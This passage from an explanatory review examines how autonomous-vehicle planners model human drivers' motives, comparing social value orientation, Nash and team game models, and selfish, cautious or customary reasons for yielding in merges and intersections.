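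The version with updated angles avoids this problem because it estimates the angle from motion already observed. But unlike the self-interested version, it adapts to each driver during the merge. A driver who has begun to slow down will probably be slower over the next second or two, so almost any parameter that reflected the change would improve the prediction. A more demanding comparison would also update something about the self-interested drivers, such as their preferred speed or following distance. If the SVO version still predicted better, there would be a much stronger case that drivers act out of concern for others.

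The estimate changed considerably during one of the merges. Two seconds in, the car trying to merge and the car in the lane both had estimated angles near 0, and the car in the lane left too little room. By five seconds, the car in the lane had dropped back and its estimated angle had become more prosocial. After the other car merged, the car in the lane closed the gap and its estimated angle returned to self-interested. These changes help the model track the driver's behavior, whether or not the driver's regard for the other person also changed.

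Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were "more competitive" than drivers already in the lane (p < 0.002). This means that their angles tended to be lower, not that they typically wanted others to lose time. A planner could use this difference to set its starting estimate for a driver it has seen little of.

### Other tests of a partial weight

The courtesy study by Sun and colleagues used held-out lane changes, and the cost function with a courtesy term predicted them better than the one without. But the two cost functions also differed in their other weights. Relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, the courteous version put about a hundred times less weight on speed and over a hundred times more on avoiding jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A driver who dislikes jerk that much would merge smoothly even if they ignored everyone else. Refitting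 all the weights was the right procedure, but it means the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the courtesy term.

Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, raise a different difficulty. Avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so it is hard to assign to either "own reward" or "other's reward". They therefore divide the reward into an individual part, $R_I$, for making progress and keeping to the intended path, and a group part, $R_G$, for keeping the two cars apart. The driver's utility is

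$$U = \cos(\theta)\, Z(R_I) + \sin(\theta)\, Z(R_G)$$

where $Z$ rescales the two parts to make them comparable. The angle $\theta$ looks like an SVO angle but has a different meaning. A driver at 0 degrees on this scale ignores collisions altogether, while a self-interested driver on the SVO scale avoids them for their own sake.

Zhao and colleagues filmed 100 minutes of rush-hour traffic at an intersection in Shanghai and extracted 613 encounters between a car turning left and a car coming straight towards it. They compared their model with a version that did not estimate the drivers' angles. Estimating the angles reduced the average distance error over the next 1.2 seconds by 9.0%, and the error at the end of that period by 14.5%.

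This supports estimating something about each driver during an encounter. It is weaker evidence that drivers care about others, because a positive angle in this model may mean only that the driver does not want to crash. Zhao and colleagues also fitted the model's other parameters to the same recordings, so the test did not use entirely new drivers.

The angles again varied with the driver's role. When the turning car waited, the drivers going straight averaged about 1 degree and the turning drivers about 11. A planner may therefore be able to use who has priority to infer part of the information the angle would provide.

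### An angle inside a neural predictor

*SocialTraj* estimates a nearby driver's SVO angle from three seconds of motion. It then predicts the driver's next five seconds with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates a trajectory by gradually removing noise from a random one. The network takes the estimated angle and the autonomous car's planned trajectory as inputs.

Its designers ran an ablation, a test that removes or fixes one part of a system at a time to measure that part's contribution. They used NGSIM and highD, the German motorway recordings that Siebinga and colleagues also used, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. The figures are average distances between the predicted and true positions.

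| Version | Error on NGSIM | Error on highD |
|---|---|---|
| No angle and no plan for the autonomous car | 0.41 m | 0.37 m |
| Angle fixed at 0° | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| Angle fixed at 45° | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
| Angle fixed at 90° | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
| Angle estimated for each driver | 0.28 m | 0.24 m |

Fixing the angle at 45 degrees predicted driving better than fixing it at either extreme, and estimating the angle worked best on both sets of recordings. One would expect this pattern if people give others some weight but differ in how much. However, fixing the angle at 45 degrees rather than 0 reduced the prediction error by only two centimetres, and estimating it reduced the error by another three or four.

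The angle in *SocialTraj* also differs slightly from a measure of concern for another person, because the model's "social" reward covers safe following distances and considerate lane changes but not the other driver's own reward. A driver at 90 degrees in this model is very careful, but not necessarily altruistic.

The scoring may favour the estimated angle too. *SocialTraj* describes these figures as minimum errors, which usually means the error of the best of several predictions. The NGSIM results fit that meaning, since the minimum error at the end of five seconds was 0.71 metres, while the root-mean-square error was 2.85 metres. The full system draws several plausible angles for each driver, so its predictions may spread out more than those based on one fixed angle, and a wider spread is more likely to include a trajectory near the true one.

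The autonomous car's plan mattered about as much as the estimated angle. Without it, the error on NGSIM rose from 0.28 to 0.32 metres. In a recording, the plan is presumably the path the car went on to drive, which a real planner would know for its own car. Predictors that do not receive this path are at a disadvantage, so the comparison with fixed angles is more informative than the larger improvements *SocialTraj* reports over other systems.

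One example gives reason for caution about the estimates. When a car tried to merge, *SocialTraj* assigned the slow car in the target lane an angle of about 135 degrees and interpreted this as strong altruism. On the SVO ring, 135 degrees corresponds to a martyr, not an altruist. This estimate may have improved the prediction, but a queue ahead would be a more ordinary reason for driving slowly.

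### Self-interest against a team total

Khakpour and colleagues came closer to isolating an assumption. They used recordings of four intersections in Washington, D.C., three of them with traffic lights, during the evening rush hour. Their model gives each driver a cost for departing from a preferred speed, leaving the lane, steering or accelerating hard, following too closely, and getting near crossing traffic. They then solved the same problem in three ways:

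| Version | What each driver minimises | How the model treats the other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Their own cost | They respond with plans of their own |
| Independent | Their own cost | They follow fixed predictions |
| Team | Everyone's total cost | One calculation chooses all the plans together |

Khakpour and colleagues fitted each of the three versions separately, using the same cost terms, vehicle dynamics and starting guess, in which each car drives as if it were alone. They found that in the Nash solutions that converged, 93% to 94% of the drivers could not lower their own cost more than 1% by changing only their own plan.

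For the main test, the researchers used cross-validation, dividing 370 encounters into ten groups and predicting each group with parameters from the other nine. The model had no data on a new driver's preferences, so it used averages for similar vehicles, such as those turning left at a traffic light. Its inputs included each car's starting position, speed and route, but not how far along the route the car would get.

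| Version | All 819 vehicles | 521 with a partner nearby | 298 without one | Fit to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 7.45 m | 7.62 m | 7.16 m | 1.00 m |
| Independent | 7.78 m | 8.09 m | 7.23 m | 1.03 m |
| Team | 7.77 m | 8.04 m | 7.31 m | 1.05 m |

A partner is a car ahead or on a crossing path that came within 20 metres. The Nash version had the smallest error in every group, and its advantage was greatest when there was a partner. The versions fitted the training data almost equally well.

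Drivers in the independent version are also self-interested, but they do not expect anyone to respond to them. Its larger error therefore does not count against the assumption of self-interest. The team version accounts for everyone's plans but does not assume self-interest, and it did no better than the independent one. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that the recorded drivers are best described as anticipating one another while pursuing their own objectives.

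The gap between the Nash and team versions was small but consistent, averaging 0.32 metres (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.45), or about 4% of the error. About 90% of the squared error lay along the car's path, so the model mostly got the timing wrong. Some of this timing error would occur under any assumption about drivers' motives, because the recordings do not include the state of the traffic lights.

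The Nash version beat the team version by 0.42 metres among cars with a partner, but also by 0.15 metres among cars without one, where a driver's regard for others should hardly matter. Some of the larger gap may therefore come from differences in the fitted parameters, or from cars further than 20 metres away.

The ranking also changed with the information available. When Khakpour and colleagues gave the models each held-out car's end point but not its arrival time, the team version had the lowest mean error, at 4.09 metres, compared with 4.33 for the Nash version and 4.41 for the independent version. None of these differences was statistically significant. An end point can reveal much of what the models are supposed to predict, because a car that stopped to let someone through will often have finished further back.

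An earlier study of a busy urban intersection, *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020), also found that a form of Nash equilibrium fitted human driving best among the models it compared. In this form, drivers usually, but not always, choose the manoeuvre that is their best response. The study left social preferences to future work, so it supports modelling drivers as imperfect players of a game but does not establish what they want from it. A Nash model's success also does not establish that drivers decide simultaneously, since Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, found that both simultaneous and sequential speed changes were common across six sets of recordings.

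### What ordinary driving leaves undetermined

A model can predict recorded traffic well and still behave badly in the encounters that matter most to a planner. Khakpour and colleagues showed this with the Nash version. They took 12 pairs of recorded vehicles on crossing or merging routes and shifted one vehicle in time so that both would reach the same point within two seconds of each other. This produced 93 encounters much tighter than those in the recordings. The model then controlled both vehicles, replanning every half second.

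The conflict weight sets how strongly a driver avoids crossing traffic that is about to come close. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 reduced the share of encounters that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%. The remaining crashes happened because the penalty for contact had an upper limit, so when two cars were nearly touching, a driver could be penalized less for contact than for braking. This is the reckless driver from the earlier discussion of SVO. A much stiffer penalty, based on the cars' rectangular outlines, eliminated collisions without causing deadlocks.

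The recordings were not enough to determine the right conflict weight. Khakpour and colleagues varied one parameter at a time, and for 71% of the vehicles they tested with a crossing partner, neither raising nor lowering the conflict weight made the fit noticeably worse. The weight on smooth steering was also undetermined for 50% of vehicles, and the weight on reaching the final heading for 96%. The recordings did show how strongly drivers tried to keep their preferred speed and avoid hard acceleration.

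The conflict weight had little effect because the recorded drivers rarely came close to one another. The conflict term acts mainly when the model predicts that two cars will come within about 3 metres, but the typical predicted separation was 9 to 13 metres. Khakpour and colleagues report results for 35 pairs of held-out cars in which one car followed the other, and for only eight in which one waited for a gap or took it. When given the end points, the Nash version predicted the correct order in seven of those eight pairs.

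This limits what the comparison between self-interest and a team total can establish. A merge into dense traffic is closer to the 93 artificial encounters than to most of the recordings. Changing the undetermined weights also affected ordinary predictions. With the conflict weight at 1,000 and the steering weight at 100, the Nash version's cross-validated error fell from 7.45 to 7.29 metres, a drop half as large as its advantage over the team version. The collision tests used only the Nash version, so they do not show whether team-minded drivers would have crashed less often.

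### How both results can be right

Schwarting and colleagues compared self-interested drivers with drivers who gave others a weight that varied from person to person. Khakpour and colleagues instead compared self-interested drivers with a team whose members all counted equally. They didn't test partial weights, so their result doesn't rule out drivers with a social value orientation of 10 or 20 degrees.

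Suppose that real drivers have an angle of 20 degrees, so they would give up about 0.36 seconds to save someone else one second. L commits first, and yielding saves M four seconds. What L does depends on how much time L would lose:

| Time L loses by yielding | Self-interested prediction | What a driver at 20° does | Team prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Continues | Yields | Yields |
| 2 seconds | Continues | Continues | Yields |
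| 6 seconds | Continues | Continues | Continues |

In this invented example, the self-interested model is wrong when yielding delays a driver by one second, and the team model is wrong when the delay is two seconds. If the two-second encounters are more common, the self-interested model will predict better overall, even though every driver cares somewhat about others. A model that gives partial weight to others' interests would predict better than either. The example shows that one set of drivers could produce both studies' results.

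The settings also differ. Schwarting and colleagues studied merges into congestion, where a driver can often let someone in with little inconvenience. Most of the vehicles in Washington were at traffic lights, which settle many questions of priority without relying on drivers' generosity. The Washington model also had to predict an unfamiliar driver's entire passage from the starting conditions and group averages. The motorway model could revise its estimate for each driver using observations of that driver, and these revisions produced its smallest errors.

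The team version also changes both the drivers' motives and how they coordinate, because it weights everyone's costs equally and computes all their plans together. Prosocial drivers who choose separately may settle on the worse equilibrium, as they can in the merge. The team version's larger error could therefore mean that drivers care less about others than it assumes, or that they coordinate less well. The 45-degree result in *SocialTraj* does not resolve this, because that system neither computes a team plan nor uses the other driver's reward.

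A more direct test would keep the Washington model's costs but add a weight like the one Kurzer and colleagues use. Each driver would then minimise their own cost plus $w$ times the sum of the others' costs. At $w=0$ this is the existing Nash version. At $w=1$ each driver minimises the total cost but still plans separately, so comparing this with the team version would measure the effect of coordination. Intermediate values would test partial concern for others. Fitting one value of $w$ per group of drivers, then predicting new drivers from the same starting information, would remove most of the advantage that a separately adjusted angle has in the motorway study. The test would need recordings with many more close encounters than the Washington intersections provided.

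## What yielding does and does not show about a driver's motives

People brake to let others in, and researchers often take this as evidence that drivers care about one another. Schwarting and colleagues use the example of a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If each driver maximised only their own reward, they argue, the oncoming driver would never brake for it. But real drivers often do, and on motorways they open gaps for merging cars. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives a similar reason for adding social value orientation (SVO) to its model of motorway drivers. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

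1. A purely self-interested driver would not brake for a car without priority.
2. Drivers often brake for such cars.
3. So drivers are not purely self-interested.

In one of the left turns that Zhao and colleagues filmed in Shanghai, a driver going straight would have reached the crossing point first, but kept slowing until the turning car went ahead. A self-interested driver might also have done this, so yielding alone does not clearly show the driver's motives.

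### Selfish reasons to brake

In the merge, a self-interested L yields once M is moving over, because yielding costs one second and a crash costs 100. L does not even need to be sure that M will go. Suppose that both drivers choose at the same time and L thinks M will go with probability $p$. Continuing costs L $100p$ seconds on average, and yielding costs $p + 2(1-p)$, or $2-p$. Yielding is cheaper when

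$$100p > 2-p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{101} \approx 2\%$$

A selfish driver therefore yields if the chance that M will pull out seems higher than about one in fifty. If a crash counts as 10,000 seconds of delay, a chance of one in 5,000 is enough. Real drivers can often wait for a better look before they brake, so they have less need to yield early, but easing off while they find out loses them little time. To an observer, easing off looks like courtesy towards a car that has not yet moved.

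A selfish driver may also yield to avoid a fine for ignoring a merge-in-turn sign, an angry honk, or part of the blame for a crash. Expected reciprocity is a weaker selfish reason. If drivers are on the ramp as often as they are in the lane, they all gain from a custom of yielding that delays the lane driver by one second and saves the merging driver four. But L will probably never meet M again, so a selfish L could benefit from the custom without following it.

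Some drivers may yield out of habit, without comparing outcomes. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) tested an "accommodating" rule on 1,678 encounters between turning and oncoming vehicles in Canada and Germany. Under this rule, a driver waits if waiting is safe enough and otherwise proceeds, without considering what the other driver wants. The rule matched 82% to 92% of encounters, depending on the dataset and the direction of the turn. High figures are unsurprising because turning drivers usually give way to oncoming traffic, and the researchers also set each driver's safety standard to whatever value fitted. The rule still reproduced most of the yielding without assuming any concern for others.

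Self-interest can also explain braking harder than necessary. Drivers approaching a pedestrian crossing often stop short of it, which looks considerate. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, reproduced this with a simulated driver that was rewarded for its own progress and comfort and penalized for breaking priority rules. The driver had to let the pedestrian cross. Braking harder made it clearer that crossing was safe, so the pedestrian set off sooner and the driver could leave sooner. This happened only when the simulated driver looked far enough ahead and accounted for how the pedestrian would respond.

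Markkula and colleagues then compared the model with 1,280 encounters between 32 pairs of people in linked driving and walking simulators. Without being fitted to these encounters, the model predicted well how timing and a zebra crossing affected who went first. It was less successful with drivers who speed up to pass before a pedestrian, because its simulated drivers sped up only slightly. Markkula and colleagues suggest that real drivers may also want to shorten the pedestrian's wait, and that SVO could capture this. If so, a driver might sometimes accelerate out of concern for others.

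### What a fitted weight can absorb

A positive fitted angle does not establish that a driver yields out of concern for others, even if some yielding does come from it. Researchers fit the model to behaviour by adjusting the angle, so the angle can make up for anything missing from the driver's own reward.

Suppose that L is self-interested and commits first, but would give up two seconds to avoid the unpleasantness of shutting M out, because M's driver might sound the horn. Continuing is then as bad for L as a two-second delay, while yielding delays L by one second, so L yields. A researcher whose model omits the unpleasantness sees no selfish reason to yield. The researcher can make up the missing two seconds by giving L a weight of one half on M's four-second wait, which is an angle of about 27 degrees.

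The two explanations predict the same behavior in this merge but different behavior in others. If M would have to wait only one second, a driver who really had an angle of 27 degrees would value that wait at half a second and would not yield, while the driver who dislikes the horn still would. If M would have to wait 20 seconds, the driver at 27 degrees would give up as much as ten seconds to help, but the driver who dislikes the horn would still give up only two.

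Sarkar and colleagues warn of a similar problem with the precision parameter, which sets how reliably a modelled driver chooses the best action. They call it a potential "catch-all", because a low value could mean that drivers are indifferent, that they are unsure how to balance several aims, or that the model is wrong. A good fit can also mislead. One of their models matched 90% of right turns at the Canadian intersection, but the drivers in it were, on average, willing to accept almost any risk.

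Zhao and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. They re-estimated the drivers' preferences in the Shanghai encounter described above with two other reward functions. One measured progress differently and the other added a penalty for jerky driving. The estimates changed in precision but followed the same trend, so the trend is less likely to have come from one arbitrary choice of reward. However, none of the three functions included blame, habit or custom, so the effects of these could appear as the same preference in all three sets of estimates.

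A low angle is just as hard to interpret. In the Shanghai recordings, the model classed some drivers who turned left ahead of oncoming traffic as competitive. They tended to start with more time to spare than the drivers it classed as cooperative (3.5 seconds rather than 2.8, p = 0.07), and the final gaps between the cars did not differ significantly. In a simulation where the driver had time to spare, turning competitively left a smaller gap and gained the driver almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that real drivers turn this way to show that they will not yield. A negative angle may therefore reflect an attempt to signal rather than a wish to beat the other driver.

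Another reason for doubt is how quickly the estimates change. *RACE-SM* (2024), which presents a controller for merging, describes SVO as an "interpersonal trait". A trait should not swing within seconds, but one driver's estimated angle went from self-interested to prosocial and back during a single motorway merge. A driver with a constant angle may still refuse to yield when yielding is very inconvenient and agree when it is less so. But if SVO fully explained the behaviour, one angle would fit the whole merge. If the angle has to change every few seconds to fit the behaviour, something the model leaves out has probably changed.

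Zhao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by allowing a driver's preference to vary with the situation. This is coherent, but it makes an angle estimated in one merge less useful for predicting how the same driver will behave in the next.

### Gaps that open early

Defenders of the argument from yielding can reply that drivers often make room before anyone forces them to. If a driver on the main road drops back while the merging car is still on the ramp, that driver is not simply reacting to a car that has cut in. To use this as evidence, researchers need to know which driver changed speed first.

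Li and colleagues measured this in nearly 12,000 interactions from six sets of recordings of motorways, intersections, roundabouts and city streets. They compared each car's speed with the speed expected from its route, and counted a change when the two differed by more than 0.3 m/s for at least 0.4 seconds. They classed an interaction as concurrent if both drivers' changes began within 0.4 seconds of each other.

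The two drivers changed speed concurrently in 34% to 59% of interactions, depending on the recordings and the type of interaction. For merges alone, the figure was 44% to 59%, so in about half of merges the data do not show who changed speed first. When one driver changed speed before the other, the order was usually stable, reversing at most once in 80% to 100% of cases.

Li and colleagues also looked for a measurable response to the first driver's change, and found one in about 41% of the pairs they could assess, which excluded pairs with no response. In the other 59%, the other driver had already begun to change speed. About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is quick for a driver to notice a small change in speed and react. Some may have been responses to something both drivers could see, such as a queue ahead.

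Even a clear order of events would not show why L yielded. L might drop back first to help M, to avoid being near a car that could swerve, or to prepare for slower traffic. Li and colleagues conclude that timing does not establish drivers' utility functions. Early gaps are evidence against the idea that drivers yield only when physically forced, but a self-interested driver who expects trouble would also open a gap early.

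### Money games and the road

Another reply draws on laboratory experiments in which people divide money with a stranger. Schwarting and colleagues cite studies in which about 50% of people were prosocial and 40% individualistic, and conclude that a model that includes social value orientation (SVO) will be more accurate than a purely selfish one. But the proportions may be different among people who are driving.

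In the money games, participants know exactly what each choice gives both people, have time to think, and face no danger from the other person. A driver has to guess how long M would wait, often within a second or two, and could be hurt by a wrong decision. The games also leave out priority, while drivers may feel that the person in the lane is entitled to continue. Someone who splits money equally could therefore refuse to yield on the road, even if their general concern for others is unchanged. Even in the laboratory, scores on one such test only weakly predicted whether people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma.

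In the motorway recordings, merging drivers had lower estimated angles than drivers already in the lane. But someone who merges at one ramp is already in the lane when they pass the next. If the estimates measured only a lasting regard for others, the two groups should have similar angles. The difference suggests that the estimates also reflect what each role requires.

Researchers could test this directly by giving drivers the money task, then observing the same people in merges where yielding delays them. If the prosocial participants yielded more often in otherwise identical encounters, the laboratory scores would have some value for predicting behavior on the road. The recordings that Schwarting and colleagues used do not allow this comparison, because nobody had given those drivers the money task.

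### Customs about who goes first

People can yield because of a shared custom, without weighing the other person's outcome. The scoring in the crossing experiment by Yang and colleagues makes the selfish incentives explicit. Each player began a round with 50 points, lost some for changing speed, and gained 50 for crossing first. If they collided, both players lost all their points, and the vehicle player lost another 100 and the pedestrian player another 150.

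Suppose giving way leaves a player with 50 points, ignoring the cost of changing speed. Going earns 100 if the other player gives way. A self-interested vehicle player should then go only if the chance that the other also goes is below 25%. For the pedestrian player, who loses more in a collision, the limit is 20%. Self-interested pedestrian players should therefore give way more readily, and the vehicle did cross first more often when the two started from equal conditions.

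The crossing order also depended on which player had the better starting position and speed. Yang and colleagues call this "advantage awareness" and list it as one of three principles behind successful coordination, along with the complementary roles described above and an outcome that becomes predictable early. Even selfish players can keep to a custom of letting the player with the advantage go first, because once both expect it, neither gains by breaking it.

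The experiment did little to encourage concern for others. The researchers hid each partner's identity to limit reciprocity and paid participants according to their final rank, so helping someone else score could cost a player money. Participants still coordinated in most rounds, but they were playing for points with a keyboard, and the scoring gave them strong selfish reasons to avoid a collision.

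The SVO angles in this study cannot show whether drivers yield out of custom or out of concern for others, because the angles partly reflect who is giving way at each moment. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they identify regularities in behaviour without explaining where these come from.

### Caution instead of concern

Drivers also differ in how much risk they will accept, and a cautious driver may yield often without caring whether the other person gets home sooner. Chandra, Wang and colleagues build this into a planner by scoring uncertain costs with a formula called entropic risk:

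$$J = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta C}\right]$$

Here $C$ is the driver's own cost and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possible outcomes. When $\theta$ is close to zero, $J$ is close to the ordinary average cost. A positive $\theta$ gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

Suppose that L thinks there is a 1% chance that M will go. On average, L loses 1 second by continuing and 1.99 seconds by yielding, so a risk-neutral L continues. With $\theta = 0.02$, the risk-adjusted loss from continuing rises to about 3.1 seconds while the loss from yielding stays at about 1.99, so L yields even though it is still entirely self-interested.

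*Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which yielding was more likely when either driver was risk-averse. This shows that caution can lead to yielding, but it is not evidence about why people yield.

*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) compares a risk model with human merges. Nine pairs of people each completed 110 merges in a simulator, controlling only their speed. Neither driver had the right of way, and they could communicate only through the movements of their cars.

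Each modelled driver plans a comfortable path and forms a belief about where the other car will be. If the perceived chance of a collision exceeds a personal threshold, the driver changes the plan. Traffic rules and customs shift the threshold, so a driver who is behind, for example, has more reason to act. The model gives no weight to the other driver's reward.

The fitted model reproduced who tended to go first and how much each person contributed to avoiding a collision. The average gap was 4.8 metres in the model and 4.5 metres among the human drivers, and there were 29 and 28 collisions, respectively, out of 990. In one pair, the driver on the left made most of the adjustments, and the model gave that driver a threshold of 0.49, compared with 0.63 for the driver on the right. An SVO model might have classified the left driver as considerate and the right driver as selfish.

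However, a personal risk threshold can absorb errors just as an angle can. The researchers fitted two thresholds to each driver and estimated the effect of rules and customs from the same experiment, so the thresholds or the estimated effect could partly reflect courtesy. They also asked participants to keep their initial speed and avoid a collision. Participants had little to gain by going first, so they had little opportunity to be selfish or generous. The experiment makes caution a credible explanation for yielding, but it does not rule out concern for others.

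### How far ahead drivers think

Drivers may also yield because they expect the other person to behave aggressively. In level-k models, a level-0 driver does not reason about anyone else's decisions, a level-1 driver responds as well as possible to level-0 drivers, and so on. In *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (2019), a level-0 driver assumes that everyone else will give way. Applied to the merge, with both drivers self-interested, this produces the following choices:

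| Driver's level | What M does | What L does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes | Continues |
| 1 | Waits | Yields |
| 2 | Goes | Continues |
| 3 | Waits | Yields |

Driver L, reasoning at level 1, yields because it expects the merging driver M to push in. With one more step of reasoning, at level 2, L expects M to wait and so continues, although what L wants has not changed. If both drivers reason at level 1, they hang back for each other, which might look like excessive politeness.

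The evidence that drivers reason in this way is mixed. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) cites experiments in which people reasoned no further than level 3, though the limit may depend on the game. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) found that a simulated motorway merge looked more realistic when drivers could switch levels than when each driver's level was fixed. But a level that can change during a merge is almost as flexible as a changing SVO angle. In *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, the level-k models fitted recorded driving less well than a Nash equilibrium model with occasional errors.

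Drivers' errors can also vary during an encounter. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) lets the reliability of drivers' choices depend on how far they are from the point where their paths cross. A driver could then behave differently as the cars get closer, even with the same motives.

### Yielding that would be better evidence

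We would learn most about a driver's motives from yielding that disadvantages the driver, is neither forced nor required by any rule, and is unseen by anyone whose opinion matters to the driver. Suppose M has stopped at the end of the ramp and clearly will not enter unless someone makes room. L has priority, is alone in the car and has nobody close behind, but slows down anyway and loses a second. M's driver sees the gap but cannot identify L or return the favour. Fear of a crash, a fine or a bad reputation would not explain L's choice.

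Habit could still explain the yielding. To separate habit from concern, researchers could keep L's loss at one second while varying how long M would otherwise wait. A driver with an SVO of 20 degrees should continue if M would wait one second, but yield if M would wait four. A driver who yields out of habit should yield in both cases. Researchers could estimate each driver's angle from the wait at which they began to yield, then test that estimate on another day or with a different loss for L.

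Recordings of ordinary traffic seldom isolate these conditions. They usually don't show who is in the car or what the driver can see. A long wait may also make M more likely to push in, which would give a cautious L a reason to yield too. A simulator experiment could prevent M from entering without a gap and pay both participants for the time they save. Participants might still behave well because researchers were watching, so their choices would need to be anonymous. They might also follow a custom of helping whoever has waited longest, which would be hard to distinguish from concern for others because it would track their needs so closely.

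### When a planner needs to know the motive

In familiar conditions, a planner may not need to know why drivers yield. If 80% of drivers make room at a particular ramp in similar traffic, the planner can use that figure whether they are being considerate, being cautious or following a custom. It can also learn how speed, distance and queue length affect yielding without assuming a motive.

A driver's motive matters more when conditions change. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an L who currently yields when M would otherwise wait four seconds.

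| Why L yields now | M clearly will not enter without a gap | M would otherwise wait only one second | A new sign gives L priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate concern for M (20°) | Yields | Continues | Yields |
| Fear that M will pull out | Continues | Yields | Continues if the sign makes M likely to wait |
| Custom of letting people in | Yields | Yields | Continues if the sign replaces the custom |
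| Habit | Yields | Yields | Yields at first |

A planner trained only on the original ramp could predict all four drivers correctly there but mispredict several of them after the change. The autonomous car can cause such a change even if people's attitudes to driverless cars play no part. If it always waits at the end of the ramp until someone makes room, drivers who yielded because they feared it would pull out no longer have that reason to slow down.

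## What happens when the planner is wrong about the other driver

If the planner predicts that L will yield but L continues, M pulls out in front of L, and one of them has to brake hard to avoid a crash. If the planner predicts that L will continue but L would have yielded, M waits unnecessarily.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose that L yields with probability $p$ whatever M does. Going then costs M $100(1-p)$ seconds on average. Waiting costs 5 seconds if L yields and 4 if L continues, which averages $4+p$. M should go when

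$$100(1-p) < 4+p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \tfrac{96}{101} \approx 0.95$$

The threshold is high because going by mistake delays M much more than waiting by mistake. If L continues, going delays M 96 seconds more than waiting would have. If L yields, waiting delays M only 5 seconds more than going. A planner that is 90% sure L will yield should therefore wait, even though nine out of ten of those waits will be unnecessary, so needless waiting is not always a sign of poor prediction.

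These figures are for a car that cannot abandon a merge once it starts, but real cars often can. Suppose M starts to move over and pulls back if L does not slow down, losing six seconds in total. If pulling back always works, starting the merge is worthwhile when $6(1-p) < 4+p$, or when $p$ is above about 29%. If one in 50 attempts to pull back ends in a crash, the threshold rises to about 44%. How boldly M should drive therefore depends on both how likely L is to yield and how late M can safely back out.

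Backing out can cause harm because the car may have to brake hard, as it did in the simulations by Kruse and colleagues. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres injured test drivers in Waymo and Zoox robotaxis, some of whom needed months off work. These injuries show that people in the car can be hurt even when it avoids a collision. They are not evidence of wrong predictions about other drivers, because robotaxis brake suddenly for many reasons.

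### When both cars lead or both follow

A planner can know exactly what the other driver wants and still be wrong about what that driver expects the autonomous vehicle to do. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020) studied this problem in leader-follower games in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*. They use "conflict" for cases in which two drivers disagree about who is leading and so plan for different equilibria.

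The simulations covered one car changing into a lane beside another car, with every combination of assumptions about who leads. The cars' starting positions differed by up to 6.9 metres. Each car planned four seconds ahead, and a run lasted at most ten seconds.

| Who the cars think is leading | What they try to do | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Both think the merging car leads | It merges ahead and the other yields | 6.25 s |
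| Both think the car in the lane leads | It continues and the other merges behind | 4.87 s |
| Each thinks it leads itself | One merges ahead and the other continues | 9.89 s |
| Each thinks the other leads | One tries to merge behind and the other yields | 10.0 s |

Runs that ended in a collision or a standoff were recorded as ten seconds, so the last two rows mean that the cars almost always failed. Cars that agreed on roles still collided in some runs when the merging car tried to pass in front of a car that had started ahead of it.

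The cars replanned every 0.4 seconds but never reconsidered who was leading. A human driver who sees the other car holding back will often go. The simulation therefore shows how much a wrong assumption matters if neither car corrects it, and probably overstates how often real encounters would fail.

Geary and colleagues then asked whether concern for others reduces conflict. They give driver $i$ an altruism weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1:

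$$r_i^* = (1-\alpha_i)\,r_i + \alpha_i\, r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the driver's own reward and $r_j$ is the other's. A weight of 0 is self-interested, 0.5 is prosocial and 1 is altruistic. In their lane change, each driver gains 1 by going first and 0 by letting the other go first. A driver with a weight below 0.5 therefore prefers to go first, and one with a weight above 0.5 prefers to give way.

The "area of conflict" is the share of all possible pairs of weights for which the drivers' plans clash. The pairs form a square, with one driver's weight along each side. The drivers clash in the quarter where both weights are below 0.5, because both try to go first, and in the quarter where both are above 0.5, because both give way. These two quarters make up half the square, so the area of conflict is 0.5. Social value orientation (SVO) also gives 0.5, with the dividing line at 45 degrees. Without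 altruism, both drivers always want to go first, so the area is 1.

The paper's own proposal, "augmented altruism", reduces the area to 0.39. Each driver values the other's satisfaction, including any satisfaction the other gets from being generous. Solving the two drivers' equations together gives

$$r_i^* = \frac{(1-\alpha_i)\,r_i + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,r_j}{1-\alpha_i\alpha_j}$$

If two drivers have weights of 0.6 and 0.9, both give way under the simpler formula and neither moves. Under augmented altruism, the driver at 0.9 yields, and the driver at 0.6 goes first because the other would be happy to yield.

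Augmented altruism reduces the total area of conflict but could lead to more crashes. Under this formula, two drivers can never both prefer to give way, so the remaining area of 0.39 consists entirely of pairs who both try to go first. Such pairs make up only 0.25 under the simpler formula. In the merge, two cars lose 200 seconds between them if both go, compared with 7 if both hold back.

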